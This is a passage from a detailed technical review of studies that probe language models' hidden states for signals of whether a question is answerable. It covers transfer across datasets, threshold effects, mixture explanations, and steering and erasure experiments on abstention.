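The other four models show the same pattern. Across all five, correct answers scored 0.82 to 1.03 higher than wrong ones on confidence but only 0.01 to 0.12 higher on answerability. Wrong answers scored 1.67 to 1.83 higher than unanswerable questions on answerability, while the difference on confidence ranged from −0.32 to 0.14.

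A negative difference means the model was more confident about unanswerable questions than about questions it got wrong. This happened with three models, but only Qwen2.5-3B's gap of 0.32 is larger than chance would easily explain. For that model, gradually raising the confidence threshold would tend to remove wrong answers before answers to unanswerable questions. A later section describes policies that avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each score.

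The training labels counted both correctly and wrongly answered questions as answerable, which could explain the small gap between their answerability scores. Wagner checked this by retraining the direction without the wrongly answered questions. The only answerable examples left were ones the model had got right, so the direction could have learned correctness instead of answerability. Held-out questions that the model answered wrongly still scored close to the correct ones, 71% to 85% of the way from the unanswerable mean to the correct mean. The AUROC between wrong answers and unanswerable questions was 0.97 or 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 between correct and wrong answers. The direction had therefore learned a little about correctness, and more in the larger models.

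This answers the objection about labels but not the earlier one about wording. A detector that recognised only quiz-like questions would also group wrong answers with correct ones, whether or not its training data included any wrong answers. A word classifier also does well on SelfAware, so the vertical stroke of the L could largely reflect genre. The horizontal stroke is less open to this objection because it depends on the model's confidence within the answerable questions.

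The results by layer fit either explanation. The answerability scores were already 0.97 to 0.99 40% of the way through each model and hardly changed after that. Correctness became easier to read in later layers for four of the five models, with the score rising from 0.79 to 0.88 in Llama. A question's genre and its answerability could both be available early, whereas predicting whether the model will answer correctly may only be possible after it has tried to recall the fact.

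### Asking the model whether it can answer

On SelfAware, as on CREPE, Wagner also asked the models directly instead of only measuring their confidence in an answer. P(IK) scored 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama as a detector of answerability, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models. P(True), a model's judgement of its own answer, scored 0.62 to 0.78. So asking some models directly gives a good deal of information about answerability, though no model's responses matched its own hidden states, and the same question worked much less well on CREPE's false premises.

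Gemma's P(IK), however, greatly overestimated its accuracy on answerable questions. It averaged 0.77 on these questions and 0.24 on unanswerable ones, but Gemma answered only 28% of the answerable questions correctly. By the formula above, a perfect forecast of Gemma's success would have scored only 0.64 on answerability, because it would also have been low for the many answerable questions that Gemma got wrong. Gemma's P(IK) scored 0.88 because it depended more on the kind of question than on whether Gemma could answer it.

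The Qwen models all scored slightly below the value for a perfect forecast. They may have responded more literally to the question about their own ability, or they may have judged that ability badly. Wagner doesn't report how well P(IK) predicted correct answers, so we can't tell which from his results.

### Predicting success before answering

P(IK) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic of whether models can predict which questions they will get right. P(IK) was not originally designed for questions that lack an answer. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each trivia question from a model, counted the share that were correct, and trained the model with an extra output to predict that share from the question alone, whereas Wagner used a yes-or-no prompt.

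For a 52-billion-parameter model, the prediction reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. It carried over unevenly to other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.624 on school-level word problems and 0.606 on completing stories.

One of their examples shows that the prediction can depend on the information available to the model, not just on the question's wording. The model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although the model's training for this task had included no such articles.

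A predictor of success might learn only which questions are hard for every model. Seo and colleagues give the example "How old is Barack Obama?", which models tend to get wrong because the answer keeps changing. A probe could recognise such questions without assessing what a particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions it answered correctly and 0.408 on the questions the second model answered correctly. The second model's averages were 0.477 on its own correct questions and 0.409 on the first model's. Each model had some information about its own abilities, but the differences of 6 or 7 points are small.

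Later research calls this kind of estimate query-level uncertainty. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, distinguish an uncertainty $U(x)$, which depends only on the question $x$, from an uncertainty $U(x,y)$, which also depends on a particular answer $y$. They ask the model whether it can answer and then calculate the probability of "yes" from the hidden states at many layers $\ell$ and tokens $t$, instead of only at the end. Their measure, Internal Confidence, is a weighted average:

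$$\text{IC} = \sum_{t}\sum_{\ell} w_t^{(\ell)}\, P\!\left(\text{yes} \mid h_t^{(\ell)}\right)$$

The weights are largest around the last token and last layer, and the method needs no labelled training examples. A question counts as known if the model's most probable answer is correct, and the researchers deliberately use only questions with definite answers. A high $U(x)$ therefore means that this model will probably answer incorrectly, not that the question has no answer.

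Other studies predict similar things from the state before the answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to predict whether the coming answer would be correct. The probes predicted this better than the models' stated confidence did, and their scores were strongly related to whether a model replied "I don't know". *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicts how often a model's repeated attempts at a problem succeed and, separately, how difficult people find the problem.

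Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters 4,000 factual questions and collected six answers to each. When a model's main answer wasn't correct, a probe at the last prompt token predicted better than first-token entropy whether any of the other five was correct. This held in all three models, or in two if abstentions were left out. The probe was no better than entropy at separating errors the model repeated from errors that varied between attempts. So even among wrong answers, being unable to reach the right answer is partly different from being unsure.

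In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), an estimate made before the answer took 25 to 44 milliseconds, while one based on a complete response took tens to hundreds of seconds because the model had to write the response first. But the early estimate gives every response to a question the same score, so it can't be used to tell a good attempt from a bad one. This matters for predicting correctness but not for detecting unanswerable questions, because answerability doesn't depend on which answer the model writes.

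None of these studies directly tests whether a model can distinguish questions it gets wrong from questions that have no answer. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) proposes a measure for this, based on whether a model attributes the problem to the question or to its own limits. Suppose a model attributes the problem to the question for 80% of unanswerable questions and 20% of the answerable ones it got wrong. The measure calculates precision from these rates, as 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, so the result doesn't depend on how many questions of each kind the test includes. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would get no credit for abstaining, because it would not have identified the reason.

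### Comparing several answers

Wagner did not test semantic entropy, a popular measure of uncertainty. To calculate it, researchers draw several answers from the model, group those that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the answers are spread across the groups. If a model gives five different capitals for one country, its semantic entropy is high, even if each answer looks confident.

Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, had already tried this on SelfAware with Llama 2, a 2023 model family. They compared it with two measures based on answer probability and with a count of hedge words such as "perhaps" and "maybe". The table gives AUROC for the chat version. All of TriviaQA's questions have answers.

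| Measure | Correct or wrong answer (TriviaQA) | Answerable or unanswerable question (SelfAware) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Entropy over several answers | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Probability of one answer | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Hedge words | 0.51 | 0.75 |

Comparing several answers therefore helped very little with answerability, at least on this older model. The three statistical measures predicted whether an answer was correct but were poor at detecting unanswerable questions, while hedge words were better at detecting unanswerable questions but poor at predicting correctness. None of these measures used hidden states. A threshold on the number of hedge words detected nearly half of the unanswerable questions and wrongly rejected 10% of the answerable ones.

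Wagner asked the models to answer in a few words, which left them little room to hedge, so his experiment probably understates what their ordinary replies would reveal. But the hedge words have the same weakness as the probes. Many of SelfAware's unanswerable questions are philosophical or personal, and people often use "perhaps" when writing about such subjects. A model could learn to do the same from its training text without detecting that a question has no answer.

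Semantic entropy isn't always a good guide to correctness either. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Semantic entropy separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of only 0.58, while probes scored 0.77 to 0.92. A model that has learned a misconception tends to repeat it, so its wrong answers agree with one another.

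## Do different kinds of unanswerable question share one signal?

Detectors that read hidden states can separate unanswerable questions from answerable questions that a model gets wrong. Some unanswerable questions concern a fact missing from a passage, some depend on a number missing from a problem, and some can't be answered by anyone. Hidden states might contain an unrelated signal for each kind or one general signal for all of them. To find out, researchers train a detector on one kind of question and test it on another without retraining. If the detector still works, the hidden states for answerable and unanswerable questions must differ in a similar way in both cases.

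### From one passage dataset to another

Slobodkin and colleagues tested each of their probes on the two passage datasets it wasn't trained on. The F1 scores fell but stayed well above those of the embedding-layer probes. The researchers concluded that the probes had largely detected an abstract signal for answerability, not shallow features of one dataset. However, the embedding-layer probes were a weak baseline, because they did worse than simply labeling every question unanswerable.

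Lavi and colleagues compared how well a probe and an unanswerability direction transfer among their four passage datasets. The probe's recall for unanswerable questions fell by an average of 30.2% on unseen datasets, compared with 7.4% for the direction. The direction's average macro F1 was 1.8 to 11.9 points higher than the probe's on unseen data from SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and Natural Questions, but 8.4 to 12.2 points lower on MuSiQue.

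Recall can make a detector look better than it is, because flagging more questions never lowers recall. Llama's SQuAD direction flagged 97.9% of the unanswerable questions in MuSiQue, a higher share than in SQuAD itself, but it also flagged 83.6% of the answerable ones. The MuSiQue direction missed most of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD, flagging only 18.5% of them, but it flagged just 0.4% of the answerable ones.

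Lavi and colleagues then reset the threshold for each test dataset, using that dataset's validation questions and leaving the direction unchanged. The table shows Llama's macro F1 before and after the reset, averaged from the published scores for the two classes. Cells with a single number are for directions tested on their own dataset.

| Direction from | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on RepLiQA | Tested on Natural Questions | Tested on MuSiQue |
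|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 83 | 92 → 91 | 76 → 77 | 49 → 77 |
| RepLiQA | 81 → 81 | 96 | 76 → 78 | 52 → 75 |
| Natural Questions | 80 → 80 | 91 → 91 | 79 | 57 → 58 |
| MuSiQue | 51 → 83 | 65 → 91 | 57 → 77 | 77 |

With the original thresholds, every poor result involves MuSiQue. Most of these problems disappear when the thresholds are reset, and the MuSiQue direction then works about as well on SQuAD as SQuAD's own direction. For Gemma, resetting the threshold raised the average score on unseen datasets from 73 to 79.

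The one remaining low score, 58 for the Natural Questions direction on MuSiQue, is probably a reporting error. Lavi and colleagues say the new thresholds raised the average score on each test dataset by 2.7 to 23.7 points. The 23.7-point gain matches Llama's results on MuSiQue only if that score rose to about 77.

### Why a ranking can transfer when its threshold doesn't

Suppose that every hidden state in a second dataset differs from those in the first by the same vector $s$, perhaps because its passages are longer. The score of a question with state $h$ then becomes

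$$d \cdot (h + s) = d \cdot h + d \cdot s$$

Every score moves by the same amount, $d \cdot s$, so the order of the questions doesn't change. In the invented example from the first section, the unanswerable questions A and C scored 21 and 15, the answerable questions B and D scored 14 and 18, and the threshold was 16.5. If $s$ is (2, 1), then $d \cdot s$ is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8, so A and C now score 29 and 23, and B and D score 22 and 26. The AUROC is still 3/4, but the old threshold now flags all four questions. Raising it by 8, to 24.5, gives the same classifications as before.

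The MuSiQue results fit this pattern. Its questions seem to score higher than SQuAD's whether or not they have an answer, so a threshold set on SQuAD flags too many MuSiQue questions, and one set on MuSiQue flags too few SQuAD questions. MuSiQue questions require several steps, and the direction may partly reflect how hard it is to find an answer, which could explain the higher scores.

Resetting the threshold requires labelled examples of the new kind of question. Lavi and colleagues used 800 for each dataset. Resetting it would be difficult in a deployed system, where users ask a mix of different kinds of question and nobody knows in advance how many are unanswerable.

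Kamiński and colleagues found the same problem when they tested probes on datasets left out of training. For Qwen3.5-9B and Granite 4.1 8B, the threshold flagged 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems and none of the SQuAD questions. The probes still ranked questions within a dataset better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. No single threshold could work for both kinds of question, so a system would first have to identify which kind it had received.

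The threshold also complicates Lavi and colleagues' comparison between the direction and the probe. In a permutation test with the original thresholds, the direction was significantly more accurate in 14 of 24 comparisons on unseen data. After the researchers reset the direction's threshold, that number rose to 21. But they didn't reset the probe's threshold, so the results don't show that the direction ranks questions better. A misplaced threshold could also explain some of the probe's 30.2% fall in recall.

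### Yes/no questions, equations and celebrities

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested transfer to more varied questions. Using Gemma 2 and sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 features, they searched for the individual features that best predicted answerability on 2,000 SQuAD examples. They then fitted a scale and a constant to each feature so that it could serve as a detector on its own. For comparison, they trained ordinary probes on the same examples.

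The best features reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, and the probes reached about 0.9. The researchers then tested both on four other kinds of question:

- short passages with questions in the style of SQuAD;
- passages with yes/no questions;
- equations, where an unanswerable item gives values for *n* and *u* but asks for *n* × *t*;
- questions about the age of a person in a short text, who is either a well-known actor or someone with a randomly generated name.

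At layer 31, both the features and the probe did well on the equations. A few features matched the probe on the SQuAD-style questions. The features did badly on the yes/no questions, while the probe did badly on the celebrities, where some features did fairly well. Results were generally worse at layer 20, including on the equations. Training on the yes/no questions instead of SQuAD sometimes made transfer much worse. The researchers suggest that the yes/no dataset covers only one type of unanswerability, because its makers created the unanswerable items by pairing questions with passages from other examples.

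The probes' results on new datasets also varied considerably when Heindrich and colleagues trained them on different random samples of SQuAD, even though the probes pointed in very similar directions. Small differences between probes that hardly affect results on SQuAD can evidently have a large effect on other datasets. Rewording the prompt made little difference.

When the researchers searched each dataset separately, they found a feature with over 80% accuracy every time, but these were not the features that the SQuAD search had selected. Combining several SQuAD features improved results on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on other datasets. So Gemma 2's hidden states contained usable information about every kind of question, but examples from one dataset were not enough to find the features that worked on the rest.

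Heindrich and colleagues may have found worse transfer than Lavi and colleagues partly because they measured accuracy with fixed thresholds. Without a reset threshold, Llama's SQuAD direction would have been only 57% accurate on MuSiQue, close to guessing, instead of 77%. Some of the poor results for Gemma 2 could have the same cause. Heindrich and colleagues' datasets are also less alike, and recognising that a name belongs to nobody famous may have little to do with noticing that a passage lacks a date.

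### Three grounds in six models

Kamiński and colleagues avoided the threshold problem by measuring AUROC. They tested six open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, using two datasets for each of three reasons a question can be unanswerable. SUM and UMWP contain mathematics problems with missing information, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue contain passages that lack the answer, and SelfAware and KUQ contain known-unknowns. Each dataset had 600 questions, except SUM, which had 568. They trained a probe on one dataset and applied it to another without adjusting the probe or its input scaling.

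The probes transferred well in every model between datasets whose questions were unanswerable on the same ground. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 between the two mathematics datasets and from 0.77 to 0.90 between the two passage datasets. These were logistic regression probes, the type that lost so much recall in Lavi and colleagues' study, so such probes can still rank questions well on a dataset they weren't trained on.

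Transfer between grounds was much less consistent. For each model, the researchers used the layer where the probes worked best on average on their own datasets. With four of the datasets, transfer between mathematics and passages ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. Adding MuSiQue and KUQ changed the best layer in three models, for example from 20 to 29 in Qwen3.5-9B. At the new layers, transfer ranged from 0.38 to 0.94 between mathematics and SQuAD, and from 0.17 to 0.90 between mathematics and MuSiQue.

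With an AUROC of 0.17, the detector did worse than chance, ranking an answerable question above an unanswerable one 83% of the time. The same two grounds for unanswerability can therefore seem to have shared, unrelated or opposing signals, depending on the model and layer.

Probes trained on known-unknowns transferred worst to SUM. Those trained on SelfAware scored about 0.995 on SelfAware but only 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM. The table shows this result for each model, and transfer between the passage datasets. The last column gives the SelfAware result after lexical residualization, which removes the part of the hidden state that can be predicted from the question's words.

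| Model | SQuAD to MuSiQue | MuSiQue to SQuAD | SelfAware to SUM | SelfAware to SUM, residualized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Before the first transfer test, Kamiński and colleagues set a rule for when to call the signals separate. The average AUROC across datasets had to be at most 0.65, or at least 0.20 below the average within datasets. Four of the six models met this condition with the original four datasets, two of them narrowly. All six met it when the researchers chose each probe's layer using only that probe's training dataset. But the rule averages transfer across all the datasets, so it can't show whether known-unknowns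 in particular have their own signal.

### Do known-unknowns have their own signal?

Probes trained on SelfAware have raw scores near chance on SUM, which suggests that different kinds of unanswerable question have separate signals. But Kamiński and colleagues leave the question open, because the apparent separation disappeared in some models whenever they made a different reasonable choice in the analysis.

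Residualization raised transfer from SelfAware to SUM above 0.65 in three models, probably because the original probes relied partly on the difference between philosophical and quiz questions. That difference doesn't exist among mathematics problems, so it would only add noise to the scores. Removing it could reveal a weaker signal that SelfAware and SUM share. In the other three models, the residualized probes still transferred poorly.

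If known-unknowns have their own signal, a probe trained on SelfAware should also work better on KUQ than on mathematics. After residualization on both sides, it did in four models but not in the two Gemma models. The advantage was only about 0.02 in three of those four. In the fourth, Granite 4.1 8B, transfer between the two known-unknown datasets averaged 0.78, compared with 0.53 from SelfAware to mathematics.

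The choice of layer also mattered. KUQ probes scored above 0.65 on SUM in one of six models at the layer chosen using all six datasets, and in three models at the layer chosen using four datasets.

The researchers also compared the directions themselves. The angle $\theta$ between two directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ is given by

$$\cos\theta = \frac{d_1 \cdot d_2}{|d_1|\,|d_2|}$$

where $|d|$ is the length of a direction. A small angle means that the hidden states change in much the same way in both datasets. Even two halves of one dataset gave directions 14° to 29° apart, so nobody should expect an angle of zero.

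Angles also depend on how much each entry of the hidden state normally varies. Suppose that the first entry has a standard deviation of 10, the second has one of 1, and the directions for two grounds are (5, 3) and (−5, 3). The angle between them is 118°, even though they differ only in the first entry, and only by one standard deviation. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation gives (0.5, 3) and (−0.5, 3), which are 19° apart. Whitening makes this correction for every entry and also accounts for correlations between entries.

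Kamiński and colleagues measured the angle between the known-unknowns direction and the plane containing the mathematics and passage directions, then subtracted the angle between the mathematics and passage directions. A positive difference, or gap, means that the known-unknowns direction is further from the plane than the other two directions are from each other.

| Model | Gap, original coordinates | Gap, whitened |
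|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +5.2° | −2.1° |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.2° | −0.4° |
| Gemma 4 12B | +5.8° | −1.8° |
| Gemma 4 31B | +6.2° | −2.4° |
| Ministral 3 8B | +15.9° | +0.6° |
| Granite 4.1 8B | +10.0° | +1.4° |

All six gaps in the original coordinates are larger than chance would explain. After whitening, none is reliably positive, and those for Qwen3.5-9B and the two Gemma models are reliably negative. Replacing SQuAD with MuSiQue also reversed the original gap in both Gemma models.

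A small negative gap doesn't show that known-unknowns share a direction with the other grounds. The angle between a line and a plane is the smallest angle between that line and any line in the plane, so the gap can be negative even when the three directions are equally far apart. If they were all 60° apart, the known-unknowns direction would be 54.7° from the plane of the other two, a gap of −5.3°. The evidence that known-unknowns are unusually distant disappears after whitening, but the results are still compatible with three different signals.

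More analysis of SelfAware and KUQ is unlikely to settle the question, because doing so requires known-unknowns with closely matched answerable questions.

### From passages and known-unknowns to false premises

Lavi and colleagues also tested their passage directions on questions without passages. With the original thresholds, the directions had F1 scores of 46.0 to 56.7 on SelfAware. Resetting the threshold raised these to between 71.3 and 78.7. A probe trained on SelfAware could score well by learning to separate its philosophical questions from its quiz questions. The passage directions could not have learned this contrast, because the datasets they came from lack it, so their result is better evidence of a shared signal.

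The same directions did worse on the false premises in CREPE, with F1 scores of 35.6 to 46.0 before the threshold was reset and 59.1 to 61.9 afterwards. If these are macro F1 scores, like most of the study's results, random guessing would score around 50. The directions therefore seem to contain a little information about false premises, but not enough to detect them reliably.

Wagner instead tested transfer from SelfAware to CREPE. Across five models, his SelfAware probes had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, compared with 0.69 to 0.73 for probes trained on CREPE. A detector trained on known-unknowns could therefore pick up most of what the CREPE probes detected. Both kinds of probe did worse than the difference of means from CREPE, so the SelfAware probes missed some of the available signal.

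Wagner interprets this as evidence that the two datasets share one answerability direction. The scores suggest some overlap, but two detectors can get similar scores while pointing in quite different directions. A small part of the transfer could also come from wording the datasets share.

Probes trained on SelfAware transferred better to CREPE than to SUM, although the two results come from different studies and models. This is possibly because SelfAware and CREPE both contain short, general questions in ordinary language. A probe may transfer more easily between questions of similar form, even if they are unanswerable for different reasons.

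### One signal, several signals or a mixture

If there were a single signal and nothing else affected the detectors, a probe trained on one kind of unanswerable question should rank questions of another kind almost as well as its own. But Kamiński and colleagues' probes, which averaged AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98 within datasets, often did much worse on other datasets. A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap, because AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

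The results don't fit an entirely separate signal for each ground either, since transfer between grounds would then be close to chance. Transfer between mathematics and passages reached 0.94 in some cases, and passage directions worked fairly well on SelfAware. Kamiński and colleagues also trained probes on several datasets together and tested them on a ground left out of training. These probes scored 0.94 on SQuAD and 0.81 on SelfAware for Gemma 4 31B, and 0.87 and 0.68 for Ministral 3 8B. These scores are upper bounds because the researchers chose the layer with the best result on the held-out ground.

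A mixture fits the evidence better. Suppose that a question being unanswerable on ground $g$ shifts the average hidden state by $a + b_g$, where $a$ is common to all grounds and $b_g$ is specific to one. A difference-of-means direction from ground $g$ then separates the average scores of answerable and unanswerable questions on ground $k$ by

$$(a + b_g) \cdot (a + b_k)$$

If all these parts are at right angles to one another, the separation is $|a|^2 + |b_g|^2$ on the direction's own ground but only $|a|^2$ on another. For example, if $a$ has length 1 and $b_g$ has length 2, the separations are 5 and 1, so the direction would work on both grounds but much better on its own. If the specific parts point in opposite directions, $b_g \cdot b_k$ is negative. If it is also larger in magnitude than $|a|^2$, scores would fall below 0.5, like those between mathematics and MuSiQue.

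This flexibility is also a weakness, because a mixture can fit almost any pattern of transfer if researchers can choose the size and direction of each part. Finding the common part also wouldn't show what it represents. It could be a judgement that the question has no answer, but it could also be difficulty, unfamiliarity or an inclination to abstain. An inclination to abstain is an especially relevant possibility for Lavi and colleagues' directions, which they selected for their ability to make a model abstain.

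In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) report that one direction in the hidden state separates answerable questions from impossible mathematics and code questions in models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. One impossible question was to find the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. This extends the evidence to larger models, but one direction can separate both kinds of impossible question from answerable ones even if they share no signal. If the signal for mathematics appeared only in the first entry of the hidden state and the signal for code only in the second, a detector that added the two entries would work for both. Testing a detector on a kind of question missing from its training data avoids this problem.

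*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models have several distinct directions that predict whether an answer will be correct, rather than one general direction for uncertainty. Answerability could also have several signals, although the study did not set out to compare different kinds of unanswerable question.

The number of signals also depends on how researchers group the questions. Kamiński and colleagues treat SelfAware and KUQ as examples of the same ground for unanswerability. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) separates them, describing KUQ as testing the limits of human knowledge and SelfAware as testing the limits of the model's knowledge. It also classifies datasets by whether the model must rely on a passage or on what it learned in training, and by whether the questions need several steps of reasoning.

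Those distinctions matter because, in Kamiński and colleagues' datasets, the reason a question is unanswerable is tied to its format. Both datasets with information missing from the question contain mathematics problems, both with information missing from the context contain passages, and both known-unknown datasets contain short questions with neither. Good transfer between datasets that share a reason could therefore be due to their shared format. Researchers could separate the two by writing mathematics questions that nobody can answer yet, or false-premise questions about passages. If a probe trained on ordinary known-unknowns worked on the unsolved mathematics questions but not on problems with missing numbers, the reason for unanswerability would matter more than the format.

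## Does the signal affect what the model says?

A detector can find information in a hidden state that the model's later layers don't use. To learn whether the model uses the information, researchers change the hidden state partway through the computation, let the remaining layers run, and compare the new reply with the original. If removing the information makes the model answer more unanswerable questions, or adding it makes the model abstain, something they changed affects the reply.

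### Adding, ablating and erasing

The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the unanswerability direction $d$ to the hidden state. If $v$ is $d$ scaled to length 1, the new state is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ moves the state towards those of unanswerable questions, and a negative one moves it away.

Ablation, which Davide and Collovà used on Minerva, subtracts $(h \cdot v)\,v$ from each hidden state $h$. Every question then has a score of exactly zero on the direction $v$.

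Erasure instead aims to make the label unreadable for any linear classifier. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that a linear classifier can do no better than ignore its input exactly when every class has the same average hidden state. Their method makes the averages equal while changing the states as little as possible. For two classes, their formula reduces to

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{q \cdot (h - \mu)}{q \cdot d}\,d, \qquad q = \Sigma^{-1} d$$

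Here $\mu$ is the average of all the states and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much the entries vary and how they vary together. Erasure therefore shifts each state along $d$ by an amount that depends on the state's score under $q$. Unlike $d$, the detector $q$ accounts for how much the entries vary for unrelated reasons.

In the invented example from the first section, the answerable questions averaged (2, 2), the unanswerable ones averaged (5, 4), and $d$ was (3, 2). The table gives each group's average score, $d \cdot h$, after each intervention.

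| Intervention | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 23 |
| Adding $d$ | 23 | 36 |
| Subtracting $d$ | −3 | 10 |
| Ablating the direction | 0 | 0 |
| Erasing answerability | 16.5 | 16.5 |

Adding or subtracting $d$ moves all the questions equally, so the gap between the groups stays the same. Erasure closes the gap and leaves both groups in the middle. Ablation also closes it, but does so by setting every score to zero, which is lower than the original score of any question in the example, including the answerable ones. A model that responded to this direction would then treat every question as answerable. The effect of an ablation therefore depends on where zero lies relative to the original scores.

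Erasure doesn't remove all information about the label. Suppose three unanswerable questions score 2, −1 and −1 on some direction, and three answerable ones all score 0. Both groups average 0, but the unanswerable question scores lower in two thirds of the pairs, so a detector that reversed the scores would have an AUROC of 0.67. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also makes the general point that a linear score can keep some ability to rank examples when the averages are equal. Erasure can also leave nonlinear differences between the groups.

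### Erasing answerability from Flan-UL2

Slobodkin and colleagues tested this erasure on Flan-UL2. They fitted it to last-layer states from SQuAD 2.0 training questions, using the prompt without a hint, and applied it to the test questions at the first generation step.

After the erasure, Flan-UL2's F1 for recognising unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Judging from the published scores, it abstained on about 33% of the unanswerable questions before the erasure and about 18% afterwards, and almost never on answerable ones either time. When an abstention in any of three candidate replies counted, F1 fell from 65.4 to 32.7. Including the lower-ranked replies added about 15 points before the erasure but only 1.5 afterwards, so most of the abstentions in those replies had disappeared too.

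The erasure also somewhat damaged replies to answerable questions. The share that exactly matched the correct answer fell from 87.1% to 82.0%, but word overlap fell only from 94.1 to 91.8, so many of the lost matches were probably small changes in wording. Erasing a random direction in the same way would show how much of the drop in abstention comes simply from disturbing the hidden state.

So the information that a linear classifier can read from this state does influence the reply. But the result is limited by the choice of the last layer, after which the model only converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Changing that state at the first step directly affects only the first token, which then influences the rest of the reply. The erased difference could have been an already computed tendency to produce words like "unanswerable", rather than the recognition that the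 question can't be answered.

Erasing the information from a middle layer would be a better test of recognition, because the model would still have to turn that recognition into a reply. But this test could still fail if researchers erased the information from only one token's state, because later layers could recover it from the other tokens.

The erasure was also incomplete, since the model still abstained on 18% of the unanswerable questions and hardly any answerable ones. This is expected, because a method fitted to 800 training examples, each with thousands of numbers, will only approximately equalise the two groups' averages on new questions.

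### Pushing newer models towards abstention

Lavi and colleagues instead added the unanswerability direction at a middle layer, at the layer and position their selection method had chosen for each model and dataset. They varied the strength from $\alpha = -2$ to $\alpha = 2$, and the prompt always included an instruction to reply "unanswerable" where appropriate. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to classify each reply as an abstention or not. Its classifications had matched the researchers' own on all 50 replies in a trial.

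| Strength | Abstention on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = -2$ | 2.0% | 19.4% |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 95.2% | 96.8% |

These figures are averages across the datasets. The researchers report abstention in 96% of cases at $\alpha = 2$, which is the average of the two groups. Strong steering thus makes the model reject nearly every question, including those that the passage answers. This shows that the direction can control abstention, but strong steering wouldn't make the model better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions.

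Lavi and colleagues describe the negative strengths as ablating the direction, but they subtracted a fixed amount from every state rather than setting the scores to zero. After the subtraction, the models still abstained on nearly a fifth of the unanswerable questions and only 2.0% of the answerable ones, so some information about answerability must have reached the reply in some other way. The intervention changed only one token's state at one layer, so later layers could still draw on the passage and question through attention.

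The size of these pushes is unclear. As written, the formula scales the direction to length 1 before multiplying it by $\alpha$. A push of length 2 would be tiny in Gemma-3-12B, where Sadeghi and Becker measured within-class variation equivalent to a standard deviation of roughly 60 to 80 in each of several thousand entries. More likely, $\alpha$ multiplies the original difference of means. In that case, $\alpha = 1$ would move the average answerable question to where the average unanswerable one lies, and $\alpha = 2$ would move it twice as far, so the replies would come from states well outside the usual range.

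The researchers measured abstention on the same validation questions they had used to choose the direction. This could slightly exaggerate the effect, but it can't explain why the model went from almost never abstaining to almost always abstaining.

### Recognising a gap or preparing to abstain

Lavi and colleagues take these results as evidence that the direction represents unanswerability. But a direction that represented only a decision to abstain would give much the same results. The direction was also chosen for making the model say "unanswerable", so it is unsurprising that it does.

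A simple model shows how recognition and the decision can end up in the same direction. Suppose that a passage without the answer shifts the hidden state by $a$, and that preparing to abstain shifts it by $b$. If the model prepares to abstain on a share $r_u$ of unanswerable questions and $r_a$ of answerable ones, the difference of means is

$$d = a + (r_u - r_a)\,b$$

If the shares are 0.8 and 0.1, for example, $d = a + 0.7b$. Adding $d$ to an answerable question's state adds most of $b$ along with $a$. The model could abstain because of $b$ even if its later layers ignored $a$. Choosing the layer and position with the strongest effect on the reply would increase this risk, because it favours places where $b$ is large.

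In the RepLiQA results, the direction flagged many questions that the models went on to answer, which suggests that $a$ isn't zero. But this is evidence about what the direction can detect, and the part of it that detects a missing answer may not be the part that changes the reply.

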